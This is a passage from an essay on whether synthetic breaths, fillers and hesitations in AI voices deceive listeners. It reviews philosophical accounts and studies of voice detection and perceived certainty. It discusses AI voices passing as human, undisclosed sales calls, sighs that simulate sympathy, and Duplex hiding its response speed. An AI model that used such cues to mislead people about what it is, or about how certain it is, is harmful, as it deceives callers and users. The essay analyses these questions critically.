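*Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) distinguishes *anthropomorphism*, in which a user perceives human-like qualities in a robot, from *anthropomimesis*, in which a developer designs human-like features into it. This distinction helps assign responsibility. If a listener hears kindness in a flat, mechanical voice, the impression comes mainly from the listener. With Dessa's laughter, part of the impression comes from Block, which trained the model on recordings of people laughing.

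Knowing that some listeners will form a false belief differs from wanting them to. A company might add breaths because they make long answers easier to follow, and foresee that a few callers will think they are talking to a person. It would then mislead those callers, but under the traditional definition it would not deceive them. If it added the breaths so that callers wouldn't recognise a machine and hang up, it would intend the false belief and would therefore be deceiving them.

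### What the listener may conclude

The argument has to be run separately for each thing that a listener might conclude, because different premises fail.

The simplest case is a sound that implies "I am human." This is false of every machine, and a listener who hasn't been told that a machine is calling may well believe it. The main uncertainty is how much the sound contributes. A lifelike voice that spoke fluently would probably fool many receptionists too, so an added "um" is responsible only for the extra listeners it convinces and the doubts it prevents. This version of the argument no longer applies once the listener knows that the voice is a machine's.

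A simulated breath implies that the speaker has a body, but it may be the least misleading of the cues for an informed listener. Anyone who knows that the speaker is software, except perhaps a young child, also knows that it doesn't need air. This is so even though breathing is extremely reliable evidence of a body in human speakers, which makes a simulated breath about as complete a fake as a sound can be. On a call where the AI isn't disclosed, the listener does believe that the speaker has a body, but only as part of believing that the speaker is human. A voice that explained its breaths by claiming to need air would be making a false statement, which is a separate problem from the sound itself.

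The message "I am thinking, unsure or listening" is harder to assess, because an announcement at the start of the call doesn't settle whether it is true. Software can have work in progress, have more or less support for an answer, or receive speech without processing it. A listener who knows this still has to find out which of these is true at that moment, and the voice may be the only evidence.

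Suppose a delivery company's assistant reads a date from a reliable database and says, "Um, Thursday." A customer might conclude that the date is provisional and call back to check. The customer knows the speaker is an AI but has still formed a false belief because of a decorative cue. If the assistant hesitated only when the database gave conflicting dates, the "um" would be useful. The third version of the argument therefore depends mostly on whether the cue is functional and whether it tracks the fact that listeners infer from it. For example, a filler may accurately reflect a slow connection and still mislead a listener who takes it as a sign of doubt.

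A developer may not know whether a learned hesitation corresponds to anything. That ignorance doesn't excuse using the hesitation to make the voice seem thoughtful, because the developer is then in the same position as Michael with the bridge.

### Danaher's defence of superficial signals

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that critics of human-like machines have treated different complaints as one. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* defines robotic deception as using a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of it, to serve some ulterior end of the robot or a third party. The paper distinguishes three kinds. In *external state deception*, the robot misleads someone about the outside world, for instance about the user's health. In *superficial state deception*, it suggests that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In *hidden state deception*, it conceals one that it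 has.

Danaher writes about robots with bodies, but the categories also apply to voices. A synthetic breath or a decorative "um" looks like superficial state deception, which Danaher mostly defends. The defence rests on *ethical behaviourism*, the view that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's mental states. People can't look into a partner's mind to check that the love is real, so they judge by what the partner does. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about its user, Danaher argues, the user is justified in treating the care as genuine. This contradicts Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with machines for decades and holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling".

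Danaher adds that eyes painted on a robot shouldn't convince anyone that it can see. An observer should check whether its gaze follows people or whether it can describe their clothes. A signal deceives if it is inconsistent with the rest of the system's behaviour. A synthetic breath does badly on this check because nothing else the system does depends on air. A hesitation could pass, and someone could test this by recording when the voice hesitates and checking whether those answers take longer to find or are wrong more often.

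Using Danaher's view to defend decorative cues raises two difficulties. First, a justified belief can still be false. Victims of a good forgery often have excellent reasons to think it's genuine, and the forger deceived them by supplying those reasons. Second, behaviour is not the only evidence about a voice system. Hassan and colleagues know that their model inserts an "um" into a finished sentence, because they built it to do so. Danaher argues that the lack of a brain or biological tissue shouldn't outweigh consistent behaviour. That may be right about whether a machine could have mental states at all, but it doesn't bear on whether this particular "um" depends on one.

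Danaher also describes a more radical defence by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who see emotional signals as means of coordinating behaviour. In their view, such signals work by triggering immediate reactions, and using them "does not require any false beliefs". They judge a signal by whether it helps the two parties coordinate, rather than by whether it matches a hidden inner state. This defence suits backchannels well. If "mhmm" leads a caller to go on talking, and the system takes in what the caller says next, the sound has helped them coordinate. The defence is a poor fit for the delivery company's "um", because the customer who rings back has acted on a false belief about the date.

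Danaher is much more critical of hidden state deception, and calls it betrayal when it occurs in a close relationship. Danaher also argues that companies that sell robots as companions should accept the duties of loyalty that come with the role. Humanlike timing can mildly conceal what a system can do. Google sometimes made Duplex answer more slowly than it could, which hid its speed but probably harmed nobody. A companion app that murmured sympathetically while it collected details for advertisers would be a serious case, and the murmurs would contribute by encouraging the user to keep talking. Danaher recommends asking whose motives the signals really serve.

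### Honest and dishonest anthropomorphism

Concern about concealment came first from work on privacy. *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) proposed "honest anthropomorphism" as one of five design principles for home robots. Its example, which Danaher retells, is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. A person who looks away can't see, so the gesture falsely suggests privacy. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) extended the idea into a taxonomy of dishonest anthropomorphism and its possible harms. In Danaher's summary of their reasoning, human-like features automatically trigger expectations about how a companion will behave, and a machine with unusual capacities can easily violate them.

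Danaher objects that the label "dishonest anthropomorphism" covers both the robot that pretends to see and the robot that pretends not to, although the second is usually more harmful. For a voice, the equivalent of a robot averting its eyes while still recording would be a sound that suggests the system has stopped listening when it hasn't. Breaths and fillers rarely do this. At most, they usually hide that the speaker is a machine, and an announcement can correct that. Danaher's objection is fair, but it concerns how serious the cases are, and a false suggestion that a machine is unsure may still mislead, even if it is less harmful than secret recording.

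Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose a scale of deception. At level 0, the machine makes no human-like claims. At level 1, "transparent" deception, it has human-like features but openly reminds users that it is a machine. At level 2, "implicit" deception, it suggests that it has aims of its own and does not correct users who believe this. At level 3, it explicitly claims emotions, desires or a lasting self. Babel and colleagues think level 1 should be standard for most applications, and that level 2 needs a strong reason, such as helping someone to learn.

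It is odd to call level 1 deception if users understand the reminder and believe it. The scale is more useful for separating what a system says about itself from what it lets people assume, but it is hard to apply to a sigh. An assistant that says clearly that it is only a machine is at level 1. If it then sighs as if disappointed, it suggests an emotion without claiming one, which seems closer to level 3.

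### Natale's banal deception

Natale opens *Deceitful Media* (2021) with the Duplex demonstration and argues that the dispute over whether the program could pass as human overlooked a more common effect. Users of Alexa or Siri know they are talking to a machine, but still respond to its voice as they would to a person's. Natale calls the mechanisms behind this *banal deception*. They are ordinary, useful to the user, and seldom noticed as deception. Developers design them using what they know about human psychology, but they also leave room for the user's imagination, as when people give a bodiless voice a personality.

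Natale doesn't think users are simply fooled. People enjoy the illusion of movement in a film, and they wish a voice assistant goodnight although they know it won't sleep. For Natale, whether banal deception is acceptable depends on its consequences. A friendly voice may make a device easier to use, but it would seem less innocent if the company exploited it to influence how people vote.

Natale anticipates the objection that this makes "deception" mean little more than normal perception, and replies that deception forms a spectrum from fraud to everyday illusions, and that studying the mild cases helps explain the severe ones. That is a reasonable plan for a historian of media, but it doesn't help to decide whether a given sound misrepresents the speaker, because filmgoers who see movement in a series of still pictures don't usually hold any false belief about the pictures. *Banal Deception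 Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) stretches the term further by applying it to chatbots that give users false or misleading information, which is very different from having a pleasant voice.

Natale's account does show a possibility that the premise-by-premise argument leaves out. A breath might make people warmer towards a machine without changing their beliefs about it. If so, the breath doesn't misrepresent anything, and someone who objects to it needs a different complaint, such as manipulation. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, likewise discusses speaking machines in terms of stage magic and performance. The comparison works best for people who have chosen to use a voice assistant, and less well for a receptionist who answers a call from a machine without having agreed to take part in a performance.

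### Hard cases

When a synthetic voice narrates an audiobook and gasps as a frightened character, listeners attribute the gasp to the character rather than to whoever is reading, so the second premise fails. The narrator's own breaths between sentences aren't part of the story, and a listener who assumes that a person recorded the book may take them as confirmation. If the publisher says clearly that the voice is synthetic, the breaths are only a matter of style.

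A film studio uses a synthetic voice for a detective who hesitates before naming the murderer. The audience concludes that the detective is unsure, which is true in the story, and nobody forms a false belief about the software. The Encyclopedia describes an exception. An actor might deliver a line about a short life to make the audience think the actor is really dying, and fiction would not excuse that. Similarly, a studio could mislead viewers about the production by using realistic breaths to make them think a particular actor had recorded the part.

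Suppose a person who has lost their voice types sentences, and a device speaks them in a synthetic voice that breathes. The speaker is the person typing, who is human and has a body, so the third premise fails for both of those conclusions, even though the device's breaths don't match the person's own. A filler such as "um" can truthfully hold the person's turn in the conversation if the device plays it while they type. But if the device inserts an "um" into a finished sentence, it could make them sound doubtful about something they are sure of, such as refusing a medical treatment. The person should therefore control these fillers.

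Suppose a machine makes a sales call to someone's home, says "um" and "mm-hmm", and never discloses that it is a machine. If the company chose those sounds to help convince the listener that a person is calling, and they do, the company has deceived the listener. Marchegiani (2024) argues in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* that such systems threaten people's autonomy, because people act on a false belief about whom they are dealing with. For example, someone might stay on the line out of politeness to a caller who seems to be struggling for words. Removing the fillers would remove that pressure, but the company would still need to disclose that the caller is a machine.

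A user who knows that a voice assistant is software tells it that they have lost their job, and it sighs before answering. The user may conclude that it feels something for them, even though they don't believe that it is human or has lungs. If they take the sigh as a polite formula, like "sorry to hear that", it doesn't mislead them. If they take it as a sign of real sympathy and the company has no reason to think that the system feels any, the company has misrepresented the assistant, even though it disclosed that the assistant is software. Babel and colleagues cite Marchegiani's argument that such false beliefs can persist in people who know they are talking to a chatbot. A developer could avoid the problem by having the assistant acknowledge the bad news in words, without sighing.

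## Sounding human: do these cues make listeners take a machine for a person?

In several recent experiments, researchers asked people to tell synthetic voices from human ones, and some also asked what they had listened for. People often name hesitations and breaths as signs of a person. It is less clear whether these sounds make a synthetic voice more convincing, because researchers have rarely varied them while keeping the rest of the voice the same.

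### Hesitations in simulated scam calls

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) studied the opening lines of telephone scams. They wrote four scripts, about a compromised bank account, a tax problem, a lottery win and a game-show prize. Human speakers and a commercial speech generator, Play.ht, each produced a calm and an urgent version of every script, which made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two participants in the United States labelled each clip human, AI or uncertain, and explained their answers.

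The researchers wrote the hesitations into the scripts, so the human and synthetic versions of each script contained the same fillers. The bank caller, for example, says "Uh" before asking for the three-digit number on the back of a credit card, and "Um" just after. The researchers also added faint breathing to the synthetic clips where the software allowed it.

Participants labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly. Random choice among the three answers would be correct a third of the time. Bhatti and colleagues describe the result as worse than chance, but 50% is not a fair benchmark because they counted every "uncertain" as a mistake. They also calculated *d′*, which measures how well people separate two categories, regardless of which answer they favour. It was close to zero, meaning that participants were about as likely to answer "AI" for a human clip as for a synthetic one.

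The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. In the calm version of the bank call, 73% of participants took the synthetic voice for a person, and half took the real person for a machine.

Of the 315 coded passages in participants' explanations, 112 were about interruptions in the speech, including filler words (28), hesitations (22), pauses (19) and breathing sounds (14). Participants generally treated these as signs of a human speaker, whether a person or a program had produced them. They distrusted speech that seemed too clean, and one person rejected a human recording as "monotone and too flawless". Bhatti and colleagues call this the "imperfection heuristic". It rests on the belief that people make small errors because they are thinking as they speak, while machines speak perfectly.

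The explanations are good evidence of what participants believed about human speech, but weaker evidence that the fillers decided their answers. Participants explained each answer after giving it, so they may have looked for a feature that justified it, and the study had no clips without fillers for comparison. A filler was clearly not enough to make a voice pass as human, because the human recordings contained the same "uh"s and "um"s, yet most participants failed to recognise most of these recordings as human. Someone who reads "uh" from a script may sound less natural than someone who has lost a word. With only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, the result could also depend heavily on how those particular voices sounded.

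### How well people recognise synthetic voices

In larger studies, people do somewhat better than guessing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs software to copy 220 people's voices, and asked 300 listeners whether clips were real. Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the copies. They judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. Unscripted speech contains more natural hesitation, which may have helped, but the researchers did not test this. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, cite an earlier experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of the fakes, and conclude that people cannot reliably detect synthetic speech by ear.

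In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to listen to 20 clips and mark any stretch that sounded artificial. Five clips were authentic, five were fully synthetic, and ten were recordings of people with synthetic passages spliced in. Participants marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, compared with 3.6% of the authentic speech. In the spliced clips, where they could compare the two, they marked 29.3% of the synthetic speech.

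Erscoi and Kinnunen also combined the marks for each clip, and counted it as judged fully synthetic if the marks covered more than 70% of its length. All five fully synthetic clips fell short of that level and counted as partly synthetic. They describe detection as below chance, which is a little misleading because a participant who marked one strange word in a synthetic clip would have been right to suspect it and still have scored badly. Participants also rated the synthetic clips as more mechanical and less expressive than the authentic ones. They seem to have noticed a difference in quality without concluding that the whole voice was artificial.

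Erscoi and Kinnunen, citing earlier research, write that listeners rely on outdated signs of a machine, including abnormal pausing and breathing. In a study by Bhatti and colleagues, participants took breathing as a sign of a person. Both can be true if listeners hear an ordinary breath as human and a badly placed one as artificial. In that case, carelessly added breaths could make a voice less convincing.

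People are much better at recognising a synthetic voice when they can compare it directly with a human one. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, tested six current commercial systems against actors who had improvised as customer-service staff. Listeners heard the actor and a system speak the same words over a simulated telephone line, and chose the one that sounded more like a real person. They chose the system only 19% of the time. These voices were newer than those in the other studies, so the result suggests that people can still recognise synthetic speech. But a receptionist who answers the phone has no human version of the voice to compare it with.

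Conversation is also harder to imitate than a single sentence. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers talking to nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked 397 people to judge whether the second speaker in each dialogue was human. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The judging ended in September 2025, before full-duplex systems such as GPT-Live were released, so the figures may understate what current systems can do.

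### Voices without breaths or fillers

A synthetic voice may not need breaths or fillers to pass as human. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. They compared 40 human voices with synthetic ones, including copies of the same 40 voices, and removed breaths, clicks, stutters and hesitations from all the recordings. The copies could still sound as real as the human voices, and listeners had difficulty telling them apart.

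A voice can therefore seem human without any of these cues, at least for a sentence. The cues may still matter, though. Lavan and colleagues cleaned the human recordings too, which may have made the real people sound less human and more like the copies. Their participants also heard sentences from a standard reading passage, where listeners wouldn't expect an "um". In a conversation, a voice that never hesitates might stand out more.

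Li and colleagues partly blame the poor performance of their nine systems on missing fillers and breath sounds. Their evidence for this is circular. They asked 36 graduate students to rate each dialogue on 18 features, and the instructions defined frequent fillers and audible breathing as human-like, and rare fillers and "overly clean" speech as machine-like. A low score on these features therefore shows that a system seldom said "um" or audibly breathed, not that listeners rejected it for that reason. Three experts who knew which speakers were machines then reviewed the ratings and changed 29% of them.

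In another part of the same study, Li and colleagues used a language model to prepare two-person scripts with added fillers, and had text-to-speech software read both parts. Listeners took these voices for human between 26% and 38% of the time, more often than they did most of the conversational systems. The fillers may have helped, but the scripted dialogues also used different voices and didn't require a machine to respond to anyone, which could explain the difference instead.

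When Girard and colleagues compared the commercial systems with one another, listeners were less likely to choose the clip with more pauses between clauses as the more human one, and more likely to choose the faster clip. These results go against the belief that pauses sound human. People usually breathe between clauses, but Girard and colleagues didn't measure breaths or fillers. A pause may sound like a fault when it is silent but not when it contains a breath. The association may also be specific to customer service, where people expect a brisk manner.

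None of these experiments compared the same synthetic voice with and without its breaths or fillers. Most participants also knew that some of the voices were synthetic, which gave them a reason for suspicion that a receptionist answering an ordinary call doesn't have. Barrington and colleagues ran one test without a warning, in which they asked people whether two clips came from the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a synthetic copy, people said yes about 80% of the time. The copies were therefore convincing, but the test didn't measure whether the breaths contributed.

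### Detecting fake speech by its breaths

Computers can also use breathing to tell synthetic speech from human speech, and for a time this seemed to work extremely well. Layton, de Andrade and colleagues (2024), in *Every Breath You Don't Take*, started from the idea that synthetic voices did not reproduce breathing properly. They marked every breath in about five hours of podcasts by hand and trained a neural network to find breaths in new recordings, then ran it on audio versions of online news articles, some read by people and some by text-to-speech software.

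For each article, they calculated the number of breaths per minute, the average length of a breath and the average gap between breaths. A simple classifier using these three numbers correctly identified whether the reader was human in all 232 test articles, which lasted 33.6 hours in total. An even simpler rule, which labelled an article synthetic if any of the three numbers was zero, was right 90% of the time.

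Layton and colleagues got the perfect score under narrow conditions. The articles came from four news outlets, two with human readers and two with synthetic ones, and the outlets used for training were kept out of the test. The test therefore compared one outlet's human readers with another outlet's software. The method also needs long recordings, because people take roughly 8 to 14 breaths a minute while speaking and a clip of a few seconds may contain none. Breaths therefore can't have helped much with many of Barrington and colleagues' clips, which lasted 5.4 seconds on average.

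Layton and colleagues warned that their detector would probably do worse if synthetic voices included frequent breaths. Some now do, but no one appears to have published a test of the detector on newer voices. Later work has used breathing in other ways.

*BreathNet* (Ye, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of fake speech that uses breath as one clue among several, because synthetic breaths, they say, are still often missing or badly made. During training, a separate program marks the moments that contain breathing, and the detector gives them extra weight, so it learns from how breaths sound as well as whether they occur. Its *equal error rate*, the error rate when a detector is set to make mistakes equally often on real and fake speech, was 4.70% on one standard collection of recordings and 4.94% on another. Guessing would give 50%. Ye and colleagues report that each part of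 the system improved its results, but the error rates are for the whole detector, which also uses traces of the synthesis software.

Staněk, Frič and colleagues (2026), in *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection*, used only features related to the body and the timing of speech. They measured 36 of these, including 14 related to breathing, in more than 80,000 English recordings of at least 14 seconds. Their best classifier had an equal error rate of 21.4%, and the best result on a dataset left out of training was 32.8%. Both results are much worse than Layton and colleagues' perfect score, but the difference doesn't measure a decline in detection accuracy, because the recordings were more varied and the method was different.

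In the classifier whose workings Staněk and colleagues could inspect, longer breaths counted towards a recording being fake, while frequent breaths counted slightly towards its being real, so the classifier was using more than the absence of breathing. The rate of filler words was one of its 36 features but not among the ten most influential. Staněk and colleagues caution that some of these patterns may come from differences between the datasets rather than between people and machines.

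The simplest rule, that a voice with no breaths is a machine, is therefore less useful with newer voices, though nobody has measured by how much. A detector may still find that a synthetic breath is slightly too long or sounds wrong, but a person on the telephone is unlikely to notice.

### How a breath loses its value as evidence

As with the salon's callers, a breath becomes weaker evidence of a person as more machines produce one. Suppose that someone hears 100 human clips and 100 synthetic ones, and that 90 of the human clips contain a breath but only 10 of the synthetic ones do. Of the 100 clips with a breath, 90 are human, so a listener who hears a breath can be 90% sure that the speaker is a person.

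Now suppose developers improve synthetic voices until 90 of the 100 machine clips also contain a breath. Of the 180 clips with a breath, 90 are human, so the chance that a breathing speaker is human has fallen to 50%, the same as before the listener heard anything.

The table shows the results for a listener who keeps to the old rule, answering "human" whenever a clip contains a breath and "machine" whenever it doesn't. In every row, 90 of the 100 human clips contain a breath.

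| Machine clips with a breath, out of 100 | Chance that a clip with a breath is human | Listener's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 45 | 67% | 72.5% |
| 90 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 47% | 45% |

In the last row, the listener does worse than chance. Every machine voice now includes breaths, so the only clips without a breath are human, and the listener mistakes all of them for machines. Bhatti and colleagues' participants similarly mistook clean human recordings for synthetic ones.

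People rarely find out which voices were synthetic, so they may go on feeling 90% sure that a voice is human when they hear a breath. In the scam study, nearly half the participants said they were "very confident" about at least five clips, but their confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. One participant suggested that developers might add "nuances inserted into AI like breathing and background noises to trick people".

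Teaching people what to listen for could make this worse. Sun and colleagues describe a short course for undergraduates on features such as pitch, pauses and audible breath, which modestly improved their answers on clips they had been unsure about. Such a course helps only while these features differ between people and machines. After that, people who took it will trust machines with audible breaths and suspect people who speak smoothly. Bhatti and colleagues recommend that security training instead warn people not to treat hesitations or emotion as proof that a caller is human.

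## Sounding thoughtful, unsure or attentive

People learn to interpret an "um" or an "mhmm" by listening to other people, so they may take a machine's "um" as doubt about a date it has just given, or its "mhmm" as a sign that it has understood an address. Telling callers that the voice is a machine's does not tell them whether either interpretation is correct.

### What people infer from a human hesitation

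Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested whether listeners can hear how well a speaker knows something. They asked people general-knowledge questions and asked how strongly they felt they knew each answer. Other people then listened to the recorded replies and judged how much the speaker knew. The listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a longer wait or with a rising tone. When the speaker failed to give an answer, a longer wait raised the ratings, presumably because it suggested that the speaker had nearly remembered.

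In a further experiment, Brennan and Williams edited the recordings so that the reply came after one second or five, and compared silent pauses with filled ones. Fillers lowered the ratings of answers and raised the ratings of non-answers. Listeners therefore seem to take an "um" as a sign that the speaker is searching for something, which suggests doubt before an answer and partial knowledge before a non-answer. Brennan and Williams found no sign that "um" and "uh" meant different things to listeners, which counts against Clark and Fox Tree's later view that the two words signal different delays.

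A hesitation can also suggest reluctance. In an example from Brennan and Williams that Dinkar and colleagues repeat, one person asks to borrow a book and the owner replies, "um... all right." The borrower has permission, but the "um" makes them wonder whether the owner minds.

Listeners may rely on these cues too much. In *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025) had 50 people think aloud while answering 40 general-knowledge questions each. People who hesitated more were less confident in their answers afterwards, but their hesitations were unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

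Hesitations also affect which words listeners expect next. In *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency*, Barr and Seyfeddinipur (2010) found that people expected something new more strongly after an "um" than after a cough or sniffle. Their 92 listeners had to choose which abstract picture a speaker was describing. When a second speaker took over, expectations depended on what was new to that speaker, even if the listeners had already heard someone else describe the picture.

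Barr and Seyfeddinipur also discuss an experiment by Arnold and colleagues, in which a speaker said "click on thee uh..." and listeners expected the name of an unusual shape rather than an everyday object such as an apple. Listeners who learned beforehand that the speaker had a condition that made everyday objects hard to recognise did not expect the unusual shape, because either item could have made the speaker hesitate.

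People can therefore interpret a hesitation differently when they know why the speaker hesitates. This suggests that users could learn to ignore a voice assistant's "um"s if they knew a developer had added them for style. But users of voice assistants seldom get an explanation, as Arnold's listeners did, and the experiment produced no evidence that people can change their expectations from one sentence to the next. A voice that hesitated sometimes because of real difficulty and sometimes for style would be especially hard to adjust to.

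### How synthetic hesitations affect perceived certainty

Elmers, O'Mahony and Székely tested whether a synthetic voice can sound unsure in the same way (*Synthesis after a couple PINTs*, 2023). They trained a text-to-speech model on about three hours of lectures by one speaker at Yale. Silences, breaths, tongue clicks and fillers took up roughly 40% of the lecture time. The model then read ten sentences giving opinions about works of art, each in four versions. Fifty native English speakers from the UK rated how certain the speaker sounded, from 1 ("completely uncertain") to 7 ("completely certain").

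| Added to the sentence | Average certainty, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.90 |
| A long silence | 4.31 |
| A silence and "um" | 3.72 |
| A silence, "um", a tongue click and a breath | 3.51 |

The words were the same in every version, so the pauses and sounds lowered the speaker's certainty rating by about two points. Adding silence alone produced most of that drop. Elmers and colleagues had expected the click and the breath to restore some certainty by suggesting that the speaker had found the right word, but the ratings for the last two versions did not differ significantly. The experiment can't show what a breath does by itself because the breath always followed an "um". An opinion about a painting also has no correct answer, so the ratings measure how sure the speaker sounded, not whether listeners would have doubted a factual statement.

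Elmers and colleagues also trained a second model on the same lectures without marking the pauses in the transcripts. Given five new sentences as plain text, this model added 13 audible inhalations and five fillers without being told to. It received only the words, so it had no information about how sure anyone was of them. A developer can therefore produce a voice that sounds doubtful without intending to, and the doubt may not reflect anything in the system that wrote the text.

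A synthetic voice might still sound unsure if every "um" were deleted, because fillers are only one way to convey uncertainty. Becker, Doyle and Edwards (2022), in *Embrace your incompetence!*, cite research on synthetic speech in which words such as "well" and "right" conveyed uncertainty more strongly than tone of voice did, and the two together conveyed it more strongly still. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), which describes software for recognising hesitancy in people, distinguishes uncertainty, a state of the speaker, from disfluencies, which others can observe. It cautions that counting fillers misses gradual changes in timing, pitch and loudness.

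### Breaths and fillers as aids to comprehension

Some benefits of these sounds may not depend on what the listener believes about the speaker. In *Take a breath*, Elmers, Werner and colleagues (2021) had Amazon's speech software read 24 sentences typical of exchanges with voice assistants, about the weather, schedules and restaurant bookings. Each sentence followed a 600-millisecond breath, a 300-millisecond breath or no breath. Sixty-two listeners typed what they heard, and the researchers counted the correct words.

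Listeners got 90.2% of the words right with either no breath or the short breath, and 92.3% after the long one. The improvement was statistically significant but small, roughly one extra word in every four sentences. Most listeners were already close to a perfect score, so a breath could not raise their scores much. The sentences were also short, and listeners typed each one immediately, so we can't infer much from the result about whether breaths help people follow a long explanation.

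Only the long breath helped, although the first author thought it sounded abnormally long and the short one sounded the most natural. The researchers suggest that the breath may have given listeners more time, attracted their attention or helped them predict what was coming. Either of the first two effects could also help people who know the voice is artificial. The researchers didn't try a soft tone of the same length, so it is unclear whether the sound had to be a breath.

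There is some evidence that fillers help listeners remember what they hear. In an experiment by Fraundorf and Watson that Dinkar and colleagues describe, people remembered more of a recorded passage when it contained fillers, and less when it contained coughs of the same length. The fillers helped whether or not they came at points where speakers usually hesitate. If memory is the concern, this is a reason to tolerate a badly placed "um" in a machine's speech. But an "um" may also make a listener trust a delivery date less, even if it helps them remember it.

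### Fillers that cover a delay

Saying "um" is easier to justify when a machine needs time to answer. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 54 people wearing virtual-reality headsets talked to nine characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum. A language model took about 1.5 seconds to write each of the characters' replies. The researchers played some replies at once and held others back until 4 or 6.5 seconds had passed.

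During the wait, some characters did nothing and some displayed a rotating icon with a processing sound. Others made a thinking gesture, such as touching their chin, and spoke one of six lines chosen at random, including "Hmm, let's see..." and "Uhmmm...". When the waits were longer, participants judged that characters replied faster if they gestured and spoke than if they did nothing. The icon was not significantly better than doing nothing. For future products, 35 participants preferred the humanlike fillers, 12 the icon and sound, and 7 no filler.

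The fillers made the wait seem shorter, but they didn't significantly improve participants' other impressions of the characters, including how competent they seemed. It is also unclear how much the "hmm" contributed, since it always came with a gesture. When Maslych and colleagues asked which helped more, 16 people chose the gestures, 14 chose the voice and 24 thought they were equal. The benefit might be smaller on a phone call, where users can't see gestures.

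Earlier studies of fillers had mixed results. According to *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), users in one study preferred conversational fillers to an equally long silence, but users in another thought voice agents with fillers were less intelligent. The second result is what we would expect from Brennan and Williams's work if listeners interpret a machine's filler as a sign of doubt.

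In the experiment by Maslych and colleagues, the character's "Hmm, let's see..." correctly signaled a wait. But it also suggested that the character was thinking, which was mostly false during the longer waits, because the researchers were holding back a reply that was ready. A filler can also mislead listeners about the cause of a delay when the connection is slow.

Silence can also mislead, because a slow system may seem unsure even if it makes no sound. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier research in which people could take a wait of 4.5 to 5 seconds as a negative response, and a long silence was enough to make the synthetic art critic sound less certain. Yet an assistant that pauses to check a shop's database may give a more reliable answer than one that replies immediately from what it learned in training. A spoken update of the kind OpenAI recommends would give the customer another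 explanation for the pause.

### An illustration of informative and random hesitation

The best argument for simulated hesitation is that AI systems usually sound sure even when they are wrong. Becker and colleagues point out that developers remove the ordinary signs of error from synthetic voices, so users take "an absence of incompetence markers as an absence of incompetence". They recommend that voice systems express uncertainty, and even embarrassment, with the cues people use. If they are right, a perfectly fluent voice can mislead users about a system as badly as a hesitant one can.

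Whether an "um" helps depends on when the system says it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a voice assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. In one version, it says "um" before 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, or 120 wrong answers and 160 right ones. An answer with an "um" is therefore wrong 43% of the time (120 out of 280), compared with 20% for all answers. In the other version, the assistant says "um" just as often, but software picks the answers at random, so an answer with an "um" is wrong about 20% of the time, the same as any other.

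| | "Um" linked to errors | "Um" at random |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with "um" | 280 | 280 |
| Of these, wrong | 120 (43%) | 56 (20%) |
| Answers without "um" | 720 | 720 |
| Of these, wrong | 80 (11%) | 144 (20%) |

A customer who double-checks every answer that begins with "um" will catch 120 of the first version's 200 errors. Doing the same with the second version will catch only 56, the number the customer could expect to catch by checking 280 answers at random.

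Now suppose the customer is used to people whose "um"s are as informative as the first version's, and interprets the second version's random "um"s in the same way. On hearing an "um", the customer thinks there is a 43% chance that the answer is wrong, when the true figure is still 20%, and so wastes time on needless checks. Trusting the fluent answers too much may do more harm. The customer expects 80 of the 720 fluent answers (11%) to be wrong, but 144 (20%) are.

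Removing every "um" would not correct the second mistake. If the assistant never hesitated, a customer with the same habits would expect 11% of its answers to be wrong, when in fact 20% would be. To avoid the mistake, the customer has to know that the voice never hesitates, and so that its fluency is no evidence that an answer is right.

The two versions sound alike and hesitate equally often, so a customer would have to check many answers to tell them apart. The developer can do it easily by comparing the assistant's hesitations with a record of its errors. The illustration also probably overstates how informative human hesitations are, since Yılmaz and colleagues found no link between people's hesitations and their accuracy.

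### Whether a model's hesitation could track its confidence

To hesitate like the first version in the example, a system would need some estimate, before it speaks, of how likely it is to be wrong, and would have to pass that estimate to the part that produces the voice. If separate models write and speak, the speech model normally gets only the finished text, so the system would have to send the estimate along with it.

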